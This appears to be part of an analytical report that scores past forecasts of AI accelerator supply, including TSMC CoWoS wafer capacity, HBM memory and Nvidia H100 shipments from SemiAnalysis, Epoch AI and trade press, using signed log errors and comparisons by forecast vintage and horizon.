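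## Checking the projections of SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI

AI scenarios are usually stated in accelerators or computing power, while most forecasts of CoWoS and HBM are in wafers, gigabytes or dollars. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI convert between these units in their own projections. The projections involve several steps, and an error in one can cancel an error in another, so each step has to be checked separately.

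### SemiAnalysis and the H100

On 5 July 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia was ramping up to ship more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. The free part of their report gives no date for reaching that rate. The report also has quarterly supply estimates for Nvidia and a dozen other companies, including Google, AMD, Amazon and the three HBM makers, and a breakdown of CoWoS demand by customer. These tables would be the best SemiAnalysis forecasts to score, because they have target dates, but they are behind a paywall.

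Suppliers could have provided the inputs for 400,000 H100s a quarter at the time. Epoch AI later estimated that one logic wafer yields 28 H100 dies and that TSMC was making about 130,000 5 nm wafers a month, so the H100 would have needed less than 4% of them. At 80 GB per chip, the H100s would have needed 128 million GB of memory a year, or 44% of the HBM that TrendForce expected accelerators to contain in 2023. Packaging capacity was much tighter. If about 25 H100 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, 400,000 chips a quarter would have needed 5,300 wafers a month, two-thirds of the 8,000 that DIGITIMES reported for TSMC that June. These proportions support SemiAnalysis's view that logic wafers did not limit H100 production.

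Estimates of actual shipments in 2023 vary widely. The research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia shipped over 900 tons of H100s in the second quarter, or over 300,000 chips at more than 3 kg each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter*. Tom's Hardware put the average weight nearer 1.84 kg, which would mean more than 440,000 chips. Omdia estimated 500,000 chips for the next quarter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* found this consistent with Nvidia's data-centre revenue and a price of $20,000–40,000 per chip.

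But that revenue also includes networking equipment and other chips, which can be removed using Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia. Computing products brought in about 82% of data-centre revenue that fiscal year, the H100 accounted for roughly 80% of that, and the average price was $27,000–35,000. On those figures, the $14.5 billion included sales of 270,000–350,000 H100s. To have sold 500,000, Nvidia would have had to charge about $19,000 each during a shortage.

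The same method gives an average for each of Nvidia's fiscal years. The second row includes the H200, an H100 with more memory.

| Period | Computing revenue | H100 and H200 share | Average price | Chips per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023–January 2024 | $38.9 billion | About 80% | $30,700 | 250,000 |
| February 2024–January 2025 | $102.3 billion | About 80% | $28,200 | 725,000 |

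Nvidia therefore probably passed 400,000 a quarter around the turn of 2024, and it averaged about 80% more than that over the following year. SemiAnalysis was right about the direction and right to say "more than", but 400,000 would have been far too low as a quarterly estimate for 2024. The figure had no target date, so it has no meaningful signed log error.

Epoch AI's shipment estimates may be slightly high. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* puts production of the H100's generation much higher, at up to 1.5 million chips in the fourth quarter of 2024 alone. Nvidia's revenue from that generation was roughly $19 billion in the closest fiscal quarter, or about $12,000 per chip at that volume. That was the price of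 an H20, the weaker version for China, so 1.5 million is much too high for H100s and H200s.

In the free text, Patel and colleagues were too sceptical about Micron's schedule, since the company was supplying HBM3E to Nvidia in 2024. They had better grounds for calling it very bold of Micron to aim for a larger share of HBM than it had of DRAM, because the two shares were still only about equal in late 2025.

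They also expected CoWoS-L to ramp later in 2023. Blackwell, the first Nvidia generation to use it, began shipping in late 2024, so the prediction was about a year early for Nvidia's products.

### From CoWoS to 3-nanometre wafers

In July 2023 SemiAnalysis identified CoWoS as the main limit on accelerator production, with HBM also short, and expected the resulting GPU shortage to last through the second quarter of 2024. Later evidence supports its judgment about CoWoS. Epoch AI found that packaging was still the major bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. It also estimated that over 2025 as a whole, the four largest accelerator designers used more than 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12% of advanced logic production.

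By March 2026 SemiAnalysis had changed its view of the main constraint. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argued that one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, was now TSMC's capacity for N3, its 3 nm family of processes. Memory came next, and they described CoWoS as "tight but easing".

The main reason is that the newest accelerators from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and the processors and networking chips that go with them, were all moving to N3 at about the same time. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, and a lack of cleanroom space meant it could not fully meet demand for another two years.

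These percentages don't contradict Epoch AI's 12%. Epoch AI's figure covers accelerators from four designers as a share of all 3–5 nm production, while SemiAnalysis counts only N3 and includes the supporting chips.

According to Chiam and colleagues, moving a quarter of smartphone makers' 437,000 N3 wafers to accelerators would allow Nvidia to make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. That is only 13% of the 5.4 million chips that Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to ship in 2026, and the extra Rubins would still need memory and packaging.

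The same article implies a forecast of HBM volume, which is rare. A 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free 27,690 million gigabits of DRAM, which SemiAnalysis put at nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. That puts total HBM demand at about 35,000 million gigabits, or 4.3 billion GB, which is 50–90% more than the 2.3–2.9 billion GB estimated for 2025. The comparison is rough, partly because the 2026 figure is for demand, some of which suppliers may be unable to meet.

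SemiAnalysis's view that CoWoS is easing makes practical sense, because TSMC has little reason to build packaging lines for logic wafers it can't make. Reports since March are mixed. TrendForce relayed a report in June that the CoWoS shortfall was narrowing from 20% to 10%, but in October TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% price increase, and DIGITIMES expects the lines to be full in 2027. The lines can be full even if adding packaging capacity would produce few extra chips.

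### How Epoch AI reached 100 million

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether the computing power used to train the largest AI models could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It examined four possible limits: electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and delays in communication between chips. Its ranges are 80% intervals, so it expected the true value to fall outside about one time in five. The projection for chips has five main steps:

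1. TSMC's CoWoS capacity was 14,000–15,000 wpm in December 2023 and would reach 33,000–35,000 by the end of 2024.
2. Production of accelerator dies would grow by 30–100% a year. The range draws on growth in CoWoS and HBM and on demand forecasts from TSMC and AMD, which imply volume growth of about 35% and 60% after allowing for price increases.
3. TSMC's leading-edge logic output, 100,000–330,000 wafers a month, would grow by 5–20% a year, and about a fifth of the wafers would go to data-centre GPUs.
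4. Performance would continue to improve, at a historical rate of about 40% a year.
5. A single AI developer would hold 10–40% of the world's accelerators and could use about 80% of its share for training.

The median estimate is 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The median is easy to mistake for the world's total stock, partly because a similar number appears elsewhere in the same analysis. There, the estimate is that a training run on the existing trend would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, which would require worldwide manufacturing capacity of close to 100 million.

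A simplified version of the calculation shows how the annual growth rate affects the result. It starts with 2 million H100s in 2024, the top of the range Epoch AI cited for shipments that year, with performance improving 40% a year. One developer holds 20% of the total and uses 80% of that for training, so a single run gets 16% of the total.

| Growth in output per year | Growth in computing power per year | World total, 2024–2030 | Available for one run |
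|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 160 million | 25 million |
| 60% | 124% | 455 million | 73 million |
| 100% | 180% | 1.5 billion | 240 million |

Uncertainty about output growth accounts for nearly a tenfold difference by 2030. Uncertainty about wafers, market share and the other inputs widens Epoch AI's range further.

### Testing the steps

| Step | Epoch AI, August 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
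| CoWoS, end of 2023 | 14,000–15,000 wpm | 13,000–16,000 wpm |
| CoWoS, end of 2024 | 33,000–35,000 wpm | 35,000–40,000 wpm |
| H100 shipments, 2024 | 1.5–2 million | About 2.9 million, including H200s |
| Growth in accelerator output | 30–100% a year | CoWoS capacity grew about 159% in 2024, 49–87% in 2025 and 71–100% in 2026 (provisional) |
| Growth in leading-edge wafers | 5–20% a year | About 54% in 2025 |
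| One developer's share of accelerators | 10–40% | 10–15% for OpenAI at the end of 2025 |

Epoch AI's growth band conflicted with its own figures from the start. The analysis describes recent CoWoS growth as 30–100% a year, but its figures put growth in 2024 at 134%, from 14,500 to 34,000 wpm. Even the slowest combination, from 15,000 to 33,000 wpm, gives 120%. A band meant to hold on average until 2030 can reasonably exclude one exceptional year, but it was a poor guide to 2024, the year then in progress. Capacity at the end of 2024 exceeded the forecast by about 10%, a signed log error of +0.10.

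Every available estimate of growth in 2025 falls within the band. Growth was 87% based on the midpoints of Epoch AI's year-end ranges, 69% based on another Epoch AI estimate, and 49% based on the minimum capacity that chip sales imply. This is a weak test, because the higher figures for the end of 2025 come from forecasts and the band is wide enough to contain almost any plausible outcome.

The projection looks less accurate over the three years combined. If TSMC reaches 130,000 wpm at the end of 2026, capacity will have grown ninefold since the end of 2023, compared with eightfold at the top of the projected band.

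The wafer projection was further off. Epoch AI estimates from TSMC's revenue that the company shipped about 2.2 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2024 and 3.4 million in 2025. That 54% increase is far above the projected 5–20%. Some of it may be an artefact of using fixed wafer prices, and some probably came from filling lines that had been partly idle. Epoch AI's 3 nm estimates, at least, are close to SemiAnalysis's, at 4–13% higher in each quarter of 2025.

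Epoch AI considered that GPUs might come to dominate TSMC's leading-edge production, but left this out of its main projection. SemiAnalysis's figures suggest that this is now happening on TSMC's 3 nm (N3) lines.

### Why computing power grew faster than output

On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or by about 150%. This isn't directly comparable with the 30–100% band, which is for growth in the number of dies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit performance by the H100's, so the total rises when buyers switch to faster chips, even if they buy no more of them.

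Google's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Computing power grew faster than shipments because Google's shipments shifted toward more powerful models.

If performance per chip improves by 40% a year, increasing computing power 2.5 times a year requires 79% more chips each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers the largest systems rather than all sales, attributes growth of about 2.5 times a year equally to 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the performance per chip. Both results lie within the band, but both are growth rates for chips, not dies, and each Blackwell chip uses two large logic dies. If performance per die improved by only 20% a year, the number of dies would have to grow by 108%,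 just above the band. We therefore can't use the 2.5-times figure to confirm or refute the band without a count of dies.

Epoch AI's growth figures also differ. In January 2026 it reported growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a range of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). That period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold as H100 sales took off. The drop from 3.3 to 2.5 comes mostly from the change of period and doesn't show that growth slowed during 2026. In the October finding, Epoch AI noted some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin. Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

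### Whether the 2030 range is still on course

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of computing power by the end of 2025, which is the best starting point for checking the projections. Epoch AI's first release of sales data, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026, gave a total of more than 15 million. An extra quarter of sales probably explains most of the difference, since Epoch AI estimates that the total was about 16 million at the end of September 2025.

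The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year. New computing power in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, which implies nearly 5 million sold in 2024. The simplified calculation above started with 2 million because it counted only Nvidia's H100s. With a larger starting point, reaching the 2030 projection requires slower growth.

The next table uses different growth rates for sales from 2027 to 2030, after an assumed 2.5-fold increase in 2026 to 33 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The last column combines these figures into a rough estimate of 2030 spending.

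| Growth in computing power sold, 2027–2030 | World stock, end of 2030 | One run, with 16% of the stock | One run, with 8% | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 million | 30 million | 15 million | $0.35 trillion |
| 50% a year | 460 million | 74 million | 37 million | $1.8 trillion |
| 100% a year | 1.05 billion | 170 million | 84 million | $5.6 trillion |
| 150% a year | 2.2 billion | 350 million | 170 million | $14 trillion |

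The range of 20–400 million is still on course, and would remain so even if sales stopped growing after 2026, provided one developer could use 16% of the stock for a single run. Reaching the median of 100 million with the same 16% share would require computing power sold to grow by nearly 70% a year after 2026 and spending to nearly triple by 2030. Epoch AI warns that rapid growth in spending after 2026 is not guaranteed.

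The 16% may also be too high. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing power for all purposes, which is at the low end of the range in the 2024 model. The second-to-last column halves the share for this reason. Google owned about a quarter of the total, but Google DeepMind probably used less than half of that. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the industry, so the largest developer's share may rise.

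A shortage of electricity could limit a training run even if enough chips exist. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that an H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so 100 million would need 170 GW. The fourfold improvement in efficiency it expected by 2030 would reduce that to about 43 GW, close to the top of the 2–45 GW it thought one developer could obtain. Epoch AI therefore expected power to run short before chips did, and its overall forecast for 2030 was a run that needs about a fifth as many chips as the median of 100 million. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

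### A point estimate and a wide range

SemiAnalysis sells forecasts by company and quarter, which subscribers can compare with results within months and use to adjust their investments. Other readers get its qualitative judgements and an occasional number, such as the 400,000 H100s, often without the date needed to test it. They can still check its judgements about which component is scarcest, and its record on CoWoS in 2023 is good.

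Epoch AI published its assumptions along with its result, so anyone can test the steps. The top of its 2030 range is twenty times the bottom, so an outcome inside the range would be weak evidence that the model is good. The intermediate figures are a better test. The model underestimated CoWoS growth in 2024 and leading-edge wafer growth in 2025, and both errors made its projection of chip supply too low.

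Epoch AI also checks its estimates of past sales against what companies disclose. It estimated that Nvidia sold 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million implied by Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI suggests it may have assumed too high a price or assigned too much revenue to the previous generation of chips, but it did not resolve the difference.

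## Scoring the errors and their direction

The signed log error, ln(outcome ÷ forecast), is zero when a forecast was right, positive when suppliers built more than forecast, and negative when they built less. Small scores are close to percentages, so +0.07 means supply was about 7% above the forecast. Larger scores have to be converted with the exponential function, so +0.69 means supply was about twice the forecast and +1.10 means about three times.

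Ratios are a good way to score these errors because capacity roughly doubles each year. In June 2023 DIGITIMES reported a plan for about 15,550 wafers per month at the end of 2024 (the middle of its range), and TSMC reached about 37,500, a gap of 22,000. DIGITIMES's June 2025 forecast for the end of 2026 was 88,000, which will be 42,000 too low if TSMC reaches 130,000. The later miss would be nearly twice as large in wafers but much smaller as a ratio, 1.5 compared with 2.4. The ratio is the measure that matters for a scenario, because half the packaging means half the chips at any scale.

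Log errors are also the same size whether a forecast is too high or too low by a given factor. An outcome of 40,000 is 100% above a forecast of 20,000 but only 50% below a forecast of 80,000, although both forecasts were off by a factor of two. Their log errors are +0.69 and −0.69, which cancel in an average. Dividing a log error by 0.69 converts it to doublings. At one doubling a year, an error of +0.88 is about 15 months of growth, and an error of +0.10 is less than two months.

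### Ranges, minimums and copies

The simplest way to score a range is to use its midpoint. Either the arithmetic or the geometric mean works for a narrow range, but the geometric mean is the right choice for a range as wide as Epoch AI's 20–400 million H100-equivalents for 2030. It gives 89 million. The arithmetic mean, 210 million, is too close to the top in ratio terms because it is about half the highest value but more than ten times the lowest.

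It also helps to calculate the smallest and largest possible errors. DIGITIMES forecast 14,500–16,600 wpm and the outcome was 35,000–40,000, so the error is between +0.75 and +1.01, and the forecast was far too low whichever values are right. The error for UDN's late-2023 figure of 35,000 is between 0 and +0.13, so it may have been exactly right.

Forecasts stated as minimums need different treatment, because scoring "over 65,000" as 65,000 can make a forecast look too low when the forecaster had a higher number in mind. TSMC's May 2024 guidance of more than 60% growth a year, which Shilov reported, gives only a minimum, so it has no meaningful log error.

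Reports that repeat the same rumour count as one forecast. MoneyDJ's October 2024 figures therefore count once, although TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024), TechPowerUp and TechSpot all carried them.

Republished forecasts can also look newer than they are. On 1 November 2024, SemiMedia's *TSMC's CoWoS monthly capacity to reach 65,000 wafers next year* (2024) repeated a forecast that DIGITIMES had published in August. SemiMedia reported Citi's forecast of 90,000–100,000 the same day. A reader might conclude that analysts in November disagreed by almost half, when the 65,000 figure was at least two months old.

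Sometimes the copying is only probable. In March 2024 MoneyDJ cited a market estimate of 35,000 wpm for the end of the year and suggested capacity might exceed 40,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024). The 35,000 is almost certainly UDN's figure from November. TrendForce's researchers forecast nearly 40,000 five weeks later, perhaps based on the same equipment orders. The scores below count each of these numbers once.

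### CoWoS from 2023 to 2025

The outcomes in this table are the midpoints of the outcome estimates, which are 14,500 wpm for the end of 2023, 37,500 for 2024 and 70,000 for 2025. The table leaves out probable copies of other forecasts, minimums implied by growth rates, and the forecasts from December 2024 and 2 January 2025 that the 2025 outcome estimate is based on.

| Target | Forecast made | Forecaster | wpm | Outcome ÷ forecast | Signed log error |
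|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | June 2023 | DIGITIMES | 11,000 | 1.32 | +0.28 |
| End of 2023 | June 2023 | TrendForce research | 12,000 | 1.21 | +0.19 |
| End of 2023 | August 2023 | Liberty Times | 12,000 | 1.21 | +0.19 |
| End of 2024 | June 2023 | DIGITIMES | 15,550 | 2.41 | +0.88 |
| End of 2024 | August 2023 | JP Morgan | 29,000 | 1.29 | +0.26 |
| End of 2024 | August 2023 | Liberty Times | 25,000 | 1.50 | +0.41 |
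| End of 2024 | November 2023 | UDN | 35,000 | 1.07 | +0.07 |
| End of 2024 | April 2024 | TrendForce research | 40,000 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| End of 2024 | August 2024 | Epoch AI | 34,000 | 1.10 | +0.10 |
| End of 2024 | October 2024 | MoneyDJ | 37,500 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| End of 2025 | April 2024 | TrendForce research | 80,000 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| End of 2025 | August 2024 | Chen and Shen | 60,000 | 1.17 | +0.15 |
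| End of 2025 | August 2024 | DIGITIMES research arm | 65,000 | 1.08 | +0.07 |
| End of 2025 | October 2024 | MoneyDJ | 80,000 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| End of 2025 | November 2024 | Citi | 95,000 | 0.74 | −0.31 |
| End of 2025 | Late 2024 | Commercial Times | 90,000 | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| End of 2025 | January 2025 | TrendForce research | 77,500 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The largest error depends on which DIGITIMES figure is scored. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity* also cites DIGITIMES and gives the same capacity of 8,000 wpm at the time and 11,000 for the end of 2023, but puts the end of 2024 at around 20,000. Using that figure would reduce the error from +0.88 to +0.63. The article with the lower range mentions 20,000 as an earlier rumour, so DIGITIMES's sources had probably lowered their estimate further below what TSMC went on to build.

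JP Morgan's August 2023 analysis underestimated wafers but overestimated chips. According to TrendForce, the bank expected TSMC's expansion to supply Nvidia with 4.1–4.2 million H100s in 2024. Nvidia sold about 2.9 million H100s and H200s in the closest fiscal year, which gives a score of −0.36. For 2023, the bank expected 1.8–1.9 million and Nvidia sold about 1 million, which gives −0.62. Chips that TSMC packaged late in one year reached customers in the next, so these scores overstate the errors, but a two-month lag can't account for gaps this large. Adjusting the chip forecasts based only on the wafer score of +0.26 would have raised them when they were already too high.

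The scores for the end of 2025 rest on a weak estimate of actual capacity. Around the end of that year, Commercial Times put "today's" capacity at 75,000–80,000 wpm, according to TrendForce. That figure has the advantage of describing capacity at the time, while the 70,000 figure comes from forecasts. Chip sales imply a minimum of about 61,000 wpm after an allowance for smaller customers.

| Forecast for the end of 2025, wpm | Score if the outcome was 61,000 | If 70,000 | If 77,500 |
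|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | +0.02 | +0.15 | +0.26 |
| 65,000 | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| 77,500 | −0.24 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 80,000 | −0.27 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| 90,000 | −0.39 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| 95,000 | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.20 |

Only the forecast of 65,000 changes from too high to too low depending on which outcome is used. The forecasts of 80,000 and above were too high against all three outcomes, so the overestimates of autumn 2024 do not depend on that choice.

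### Two outcomes for 2026

The two figures in circulation for 2026 are Goldman Sachs's average for the year, 106,000 wpm, and an estimate of the December rate, 130,000 wpm. AsiaAI.FYI and TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* both give the December estimate, but both were relaying the Taiwanese press, so it has less support than two sources would suggest.

Most forecasts are for the end of the year, but the 106,000 figure is an annual average. To make them comparable, the last column of the next table converts each forecast to an annual average, assuming a steady rise from 70,000. The table also includes a November 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast of at least 120,000–130,000 wpm, up from 100,000, reported in Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025).

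| Forecast made | Forecaster | wpm | Against 106,000 | Against 130,000 | Average against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Chen and Shen | 75,000 | +0.35 | +0.55 | +0.38 |
| Before October 2024 | Earlier expectation, via MoneyDJ | 110,000 | −0.04 | +0.17 | +0.16 |
| October 2024 | MoneyDJ | 145,000 | −0.31 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Late 2024 | Commercial Times | 130,000 | −0.20 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
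| 13 December 2024 | Commercial Times | 90,000 | +0.16 | +0.37 | +0.28 |
| 31 December 2024 | SEMI Vision | 100,000 | +0.06 | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 | +0.19 | +0.39 | +0.29 |
| August 2025 | DIGITIMES | 100,000 | +0.06 | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| November 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 125,000 | −0.16 | +0.04 | +0.08 |

The earlier expectation of 110,000 and Morgan Stanley's 125,000 go from too low in the first column of scores to too high in the second, and Commercial Times's 130,000 goes from exactly right to 23% too high. These apparent overestimates come from comparing a December rate with an annual average. In the last column, which compares like with like, the 110,000 and 125,000 forecasts were both too low.

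DIGITIMES's June 2025 forecast can be checked directly because it also included annual capacity: about 945,000 wafers for 2026, excluding the "CoWoS-like" share. Goldman's total of 1.275 million gives an error of +0.30, almost the same as the table's +0.29. DIGITIMES also considered shortages relatively unlikely in 2026, but by August of that year Mydrivers put the gap between supply and demand at about 20%, according to TrendForce, so demand had exceeded the forecast by even more than supply had.

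The 2026 scores are all provisional. If TSMC falls short, Morgan Stanley's small underestimate could still become an overestimate. The forecasts of 88,000–100,000 would prove too high only if TSMC finished the year at least 23% below 130,000. A forum member replying to Nenni's post of SEMI Vision's figures had already predicted that TSMC would exceed them.

### HBM in dollars and in bits

All the dollar forecasts for HBM in the record that can be scored come from Micron, and so does the 2025 outcome of $35 billion. Using Goldman Sachs's estimate of $36 billion instead would change the scores by only 0.03.

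| Forecast made | For | Forecast | Outcome | Signed log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 2025 | Over $25 billion | $35 billion | +0.34 |
| December 2024 | 2025 | Over $30 billion | $35 billion | +0.15 |
| March 2025 | 2025 | Over $35 billion | $35 billion | 0.00 |
| December 2024 | 2024 | $16 billion | $18 billion | +0.12 |

The scores for 2025 treat Micron's minimums as exact forecasts. They also depend on which twelve months are counted. Epoch AI gives a second figure for 2025, $31.6 billion, which covers roughly November 2024 to November 2025 to match the memory in chips shipped that year. Micron's September forecast scores only +0.23 against that total, and its March forecast scores −0.10.

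There are two rough estimates of how much HBM output grew by volume in 2024. TechInsights estimated that demand grew by over 200%, meaning it more than tripled. TrendForce forecast growth of 260%, a factor of 3.6, in March 2024, which was late enough to use as a second estimate.

| TrendForce's volume forecast for 2024 | Growth factor | Score if volume tripled | If it grew 3.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
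| June 2023, memory in accelerators | 1.3 | +0.84 | +1.02 |
| Later in 2023, supply | 2.05 | +0.38 | +0.56 |
| March 2024, supply | 3.6 | −0.18 | – |

The June 2023 HBM score is approximate because TrendForce counted only the memory in accelerators. It is still close to the +0.88 for DIGITIMES's CoWoS forecast from the same month. Forecasters in mid-2023 underestimated both HBM and CoWoS by similar factors.

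The volume errors for 2025 are much less certain. Micron expected HBM to be about 6% of DRAM bits, and TrendForce expected 10%. If the true share was 7–8%, Micron's error is +0.15 to +0.29 and TrendForce's is −0.36 to −0.22. But the 7–8% estimate rests largely on a judgment that both forecasts were implausible, so the errors were bound to have opposite signs. There is no independent count of bits to check the estimate against.

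### From one vintage to the next

Excluding the undated expectation that MoneyDJ revised leaves 25 CoWoS forecasts. They show a clear sequence when grouped by when they were made, with 130,000 wafers per month taken as the outcome for 2026.

| Forecasts made | Target | Number | Range of scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2023 | End of 2023 and 2024 | 6 | +0.19 to +0.88 | +0.37 |
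| November 2023–April 2024 | End of 2024 and 2025 | 3 | −0.13 to +0.07 | −0.04 |
| August 2024–January 2025 | End of 2024 and 2025 | 8 | −0.31 to +0.15 | −0.06 |
| August–December 2024 | End of 2026 | 5 | −0.11 to +0.55 | +0.21 |
| June–August 2025 | End of 2026 | 2 | +0.26 to +0.39 | +0.33 |
| November 2025 | End of 2026 | 1 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Every forecast from mid-2023 was too low. By November the large errors had gone, and in late 2024 some forecasts were too high and others too low. Underestimates returned in mid-2025 but were smaller than those of 2023.

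The change probably began in December 2024, when Commercial Times cut the forecasts that Wccftech had relayed. The cut improved the newspaper's score for the end of 2025 from −0.25 to zero, but worsened its score for the end of 2026 from zero to +0.37.

Other sources were similarly cautious. In February 2025, SemiMedia cited industry sources who expected 75,000–80,000 wpm at the end of 2025 and 150,000 only in 2028–2029. At a constant growth rate between those dates, capacity would reach 91,000–97,000 wpm at the end of 2026, which gives a score of +0.30 to +0.35. That is close to the average for forecasts made the following summer.

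Grouping the same 25 forecasts by horizon gives a less tidy result.

| Horizon | Number | Average size of error | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 months | 6 | 0.14 | +0.11 |
| 12–14 months | 6 | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| 16–21 months | 8 | 0.32 | +0.29 |
| 24–28 months | 5 | 0.26 | +0.21 |

Errors were about twice as large beyond 16 months as at shorter horizons, but a single forecast, DIGITIMES's from June 2023, accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the average size of the errors at 16–21 months falls from 0.32 to 0.24. The negative average error at 12–14 months is weak evidence about forecasting a year ahead, because four of those six forecasts were for the end of 2025. With so few target years, the effect of horizon can't be separated from what happened in a particular year.

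### Doubling every year

A forecaster could have ignored the rumours and assumed that capacity would double each year from 14,500 wpm at the end of 2023. That gives 29,000 wpm at the end of 2024, 58,000 in 2025 and 116,000 in 2026. The next table compares doubling with other growth rates circulating at the time, with scores in brackets.

| Growth each year | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
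|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23,200 (+0.48) | 37,100 (+0.63) | 59,400 (+0.78) |
| 100% | 29,000 (+0.26) | 58,000 (+0.19) | 116,000 (+0.11) |
| 120% | 31,900 (+0.16) | 70,200 (0.00) | 154,400 (−0.17) |
| 200% | 43,500 (−0.15) | 130,500 (−0.62) | 391,500 (−1.10) |

The doubling rule did well. For the end of 2024, it matched JP Morgan's forecast and was far more accurate than DIGITIMES's. For the end of 2025, it was closer than Citi or Commercial Times, which both made their forecasts a year later. For the end of 2026, it is closer than anything DIGITIMES published, although MoneyDJ's October 2024 forecast was equally close and one from Commercial Times shortly afterwards was closer. Measured against 106,000, the rule's score for 2026 would be −0.09.

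Some of the information behind this success was available in advance. TSMC had announced in July 2023 that capacity would double in 2024. Readers could calculate the starting point from TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Demand Surges from NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell* (2023). UDN's 35,000 wpm was 20% above the original doubling target, so the base was about 14,600. A forecaster who started in June 2023 from TrendForce's 12,000, doubling it each year, would have reached 24,000, 48,000 and 96,000, with scores of +0.45, +0.38 and +0.30.

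The choice of growth rate depends more on hindsight, because anyone who picks a factor of two today already knows that capacity will have grown by an average factor of 2.08 a year if TSMC reaches 130,000 wpm. Forecasts made at the time varied. The chief executive's uncorrected remark on TSMC's July 2023 earnings call implied growth of 200%, and the TrendForce headline from November 2023 gave 120% for 2024. In August 2024, DIGITIMES's research arm forecast growth of more than 50% a year. TSMC did not say that capacity would double again in 2025 until October 2024, and its guidance for 2026 was growth of at least 60%.

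A fairer test restarts the rule each year from the latest capacity. Its one-year-ahead forecasts are 29,000, 75,000 and 140,000, which score +0.26, −0.07 and −0.07. The average absolute score is 0.13, compared with 0.15 for the published forecasts at 12–14 months. Over three years, that difference is too small to show that either method is better, but it suggests that a year's worth of supply-chain reporting added little to what TSMC had said in public.

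### Whether the forecasters were biased

Of the 25 forecasts, 16 were too low, 7 were too high and 2 were right, with an average score of +0.13. If the misses were independent and equally likely to be high or low, at least 16 of the 23 would be too low about 5% of the time. This looks like fairly good evidence that analysts tended to underestimate supply.

The forecasts aren't independent, though. TSMC dominates CoWoS, so analysts were nearly always trying to learn one company's plans, and a change in those plans moved all the errors for that year together. The average scores by target year are +0.22 for 2023, +0.24 for 2024, −0.10 for 2025 and +0.22 for 2026. Three of the four are positive, but a fair coin gives at least three heads in four tosses 31% of the time. Even four positive years would not have met the usual 5% standard, because four heads come up 6% of the time.

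The average error also depends on which capacity figure is used as the outcome. Using 106,000 instead of 130,000 for 2026 would lower the overall average from +0.13 to +0.07, though that is the mismatched comparison. If capacity at the end of 2025 was 61,000, the average for that year would fall to −0.24.

The published forecasts are also not a fair sample of all forecasts. Large numbers get more press coverage, which adds overestimates to the record. TechSpot, for example, called MoneyDJ's 140,000–150,000 "astonishing". But some older forecasts became public only when their makers raised them, and forecasts that were right from the start had no such revision to report. Morgan Stanley's 100,000 for 2026 and Mizuho's 120,000 are both known from reports of increases. Including them would overrepresent underestimates, so the scores above leave them out.

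TSMC's revision of its own equipment forecast suggests underestimation without relying on any capacity figure. Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said that by July 2026 the company's expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times its original estimate, according to Tom's Hardware. That is a revision of +0.64 in natural log terms, made by the forecaster with the best information. The figure covers all of TSMC's equipment, so it can't be applied directly to CoWoS, and it describes only one year.

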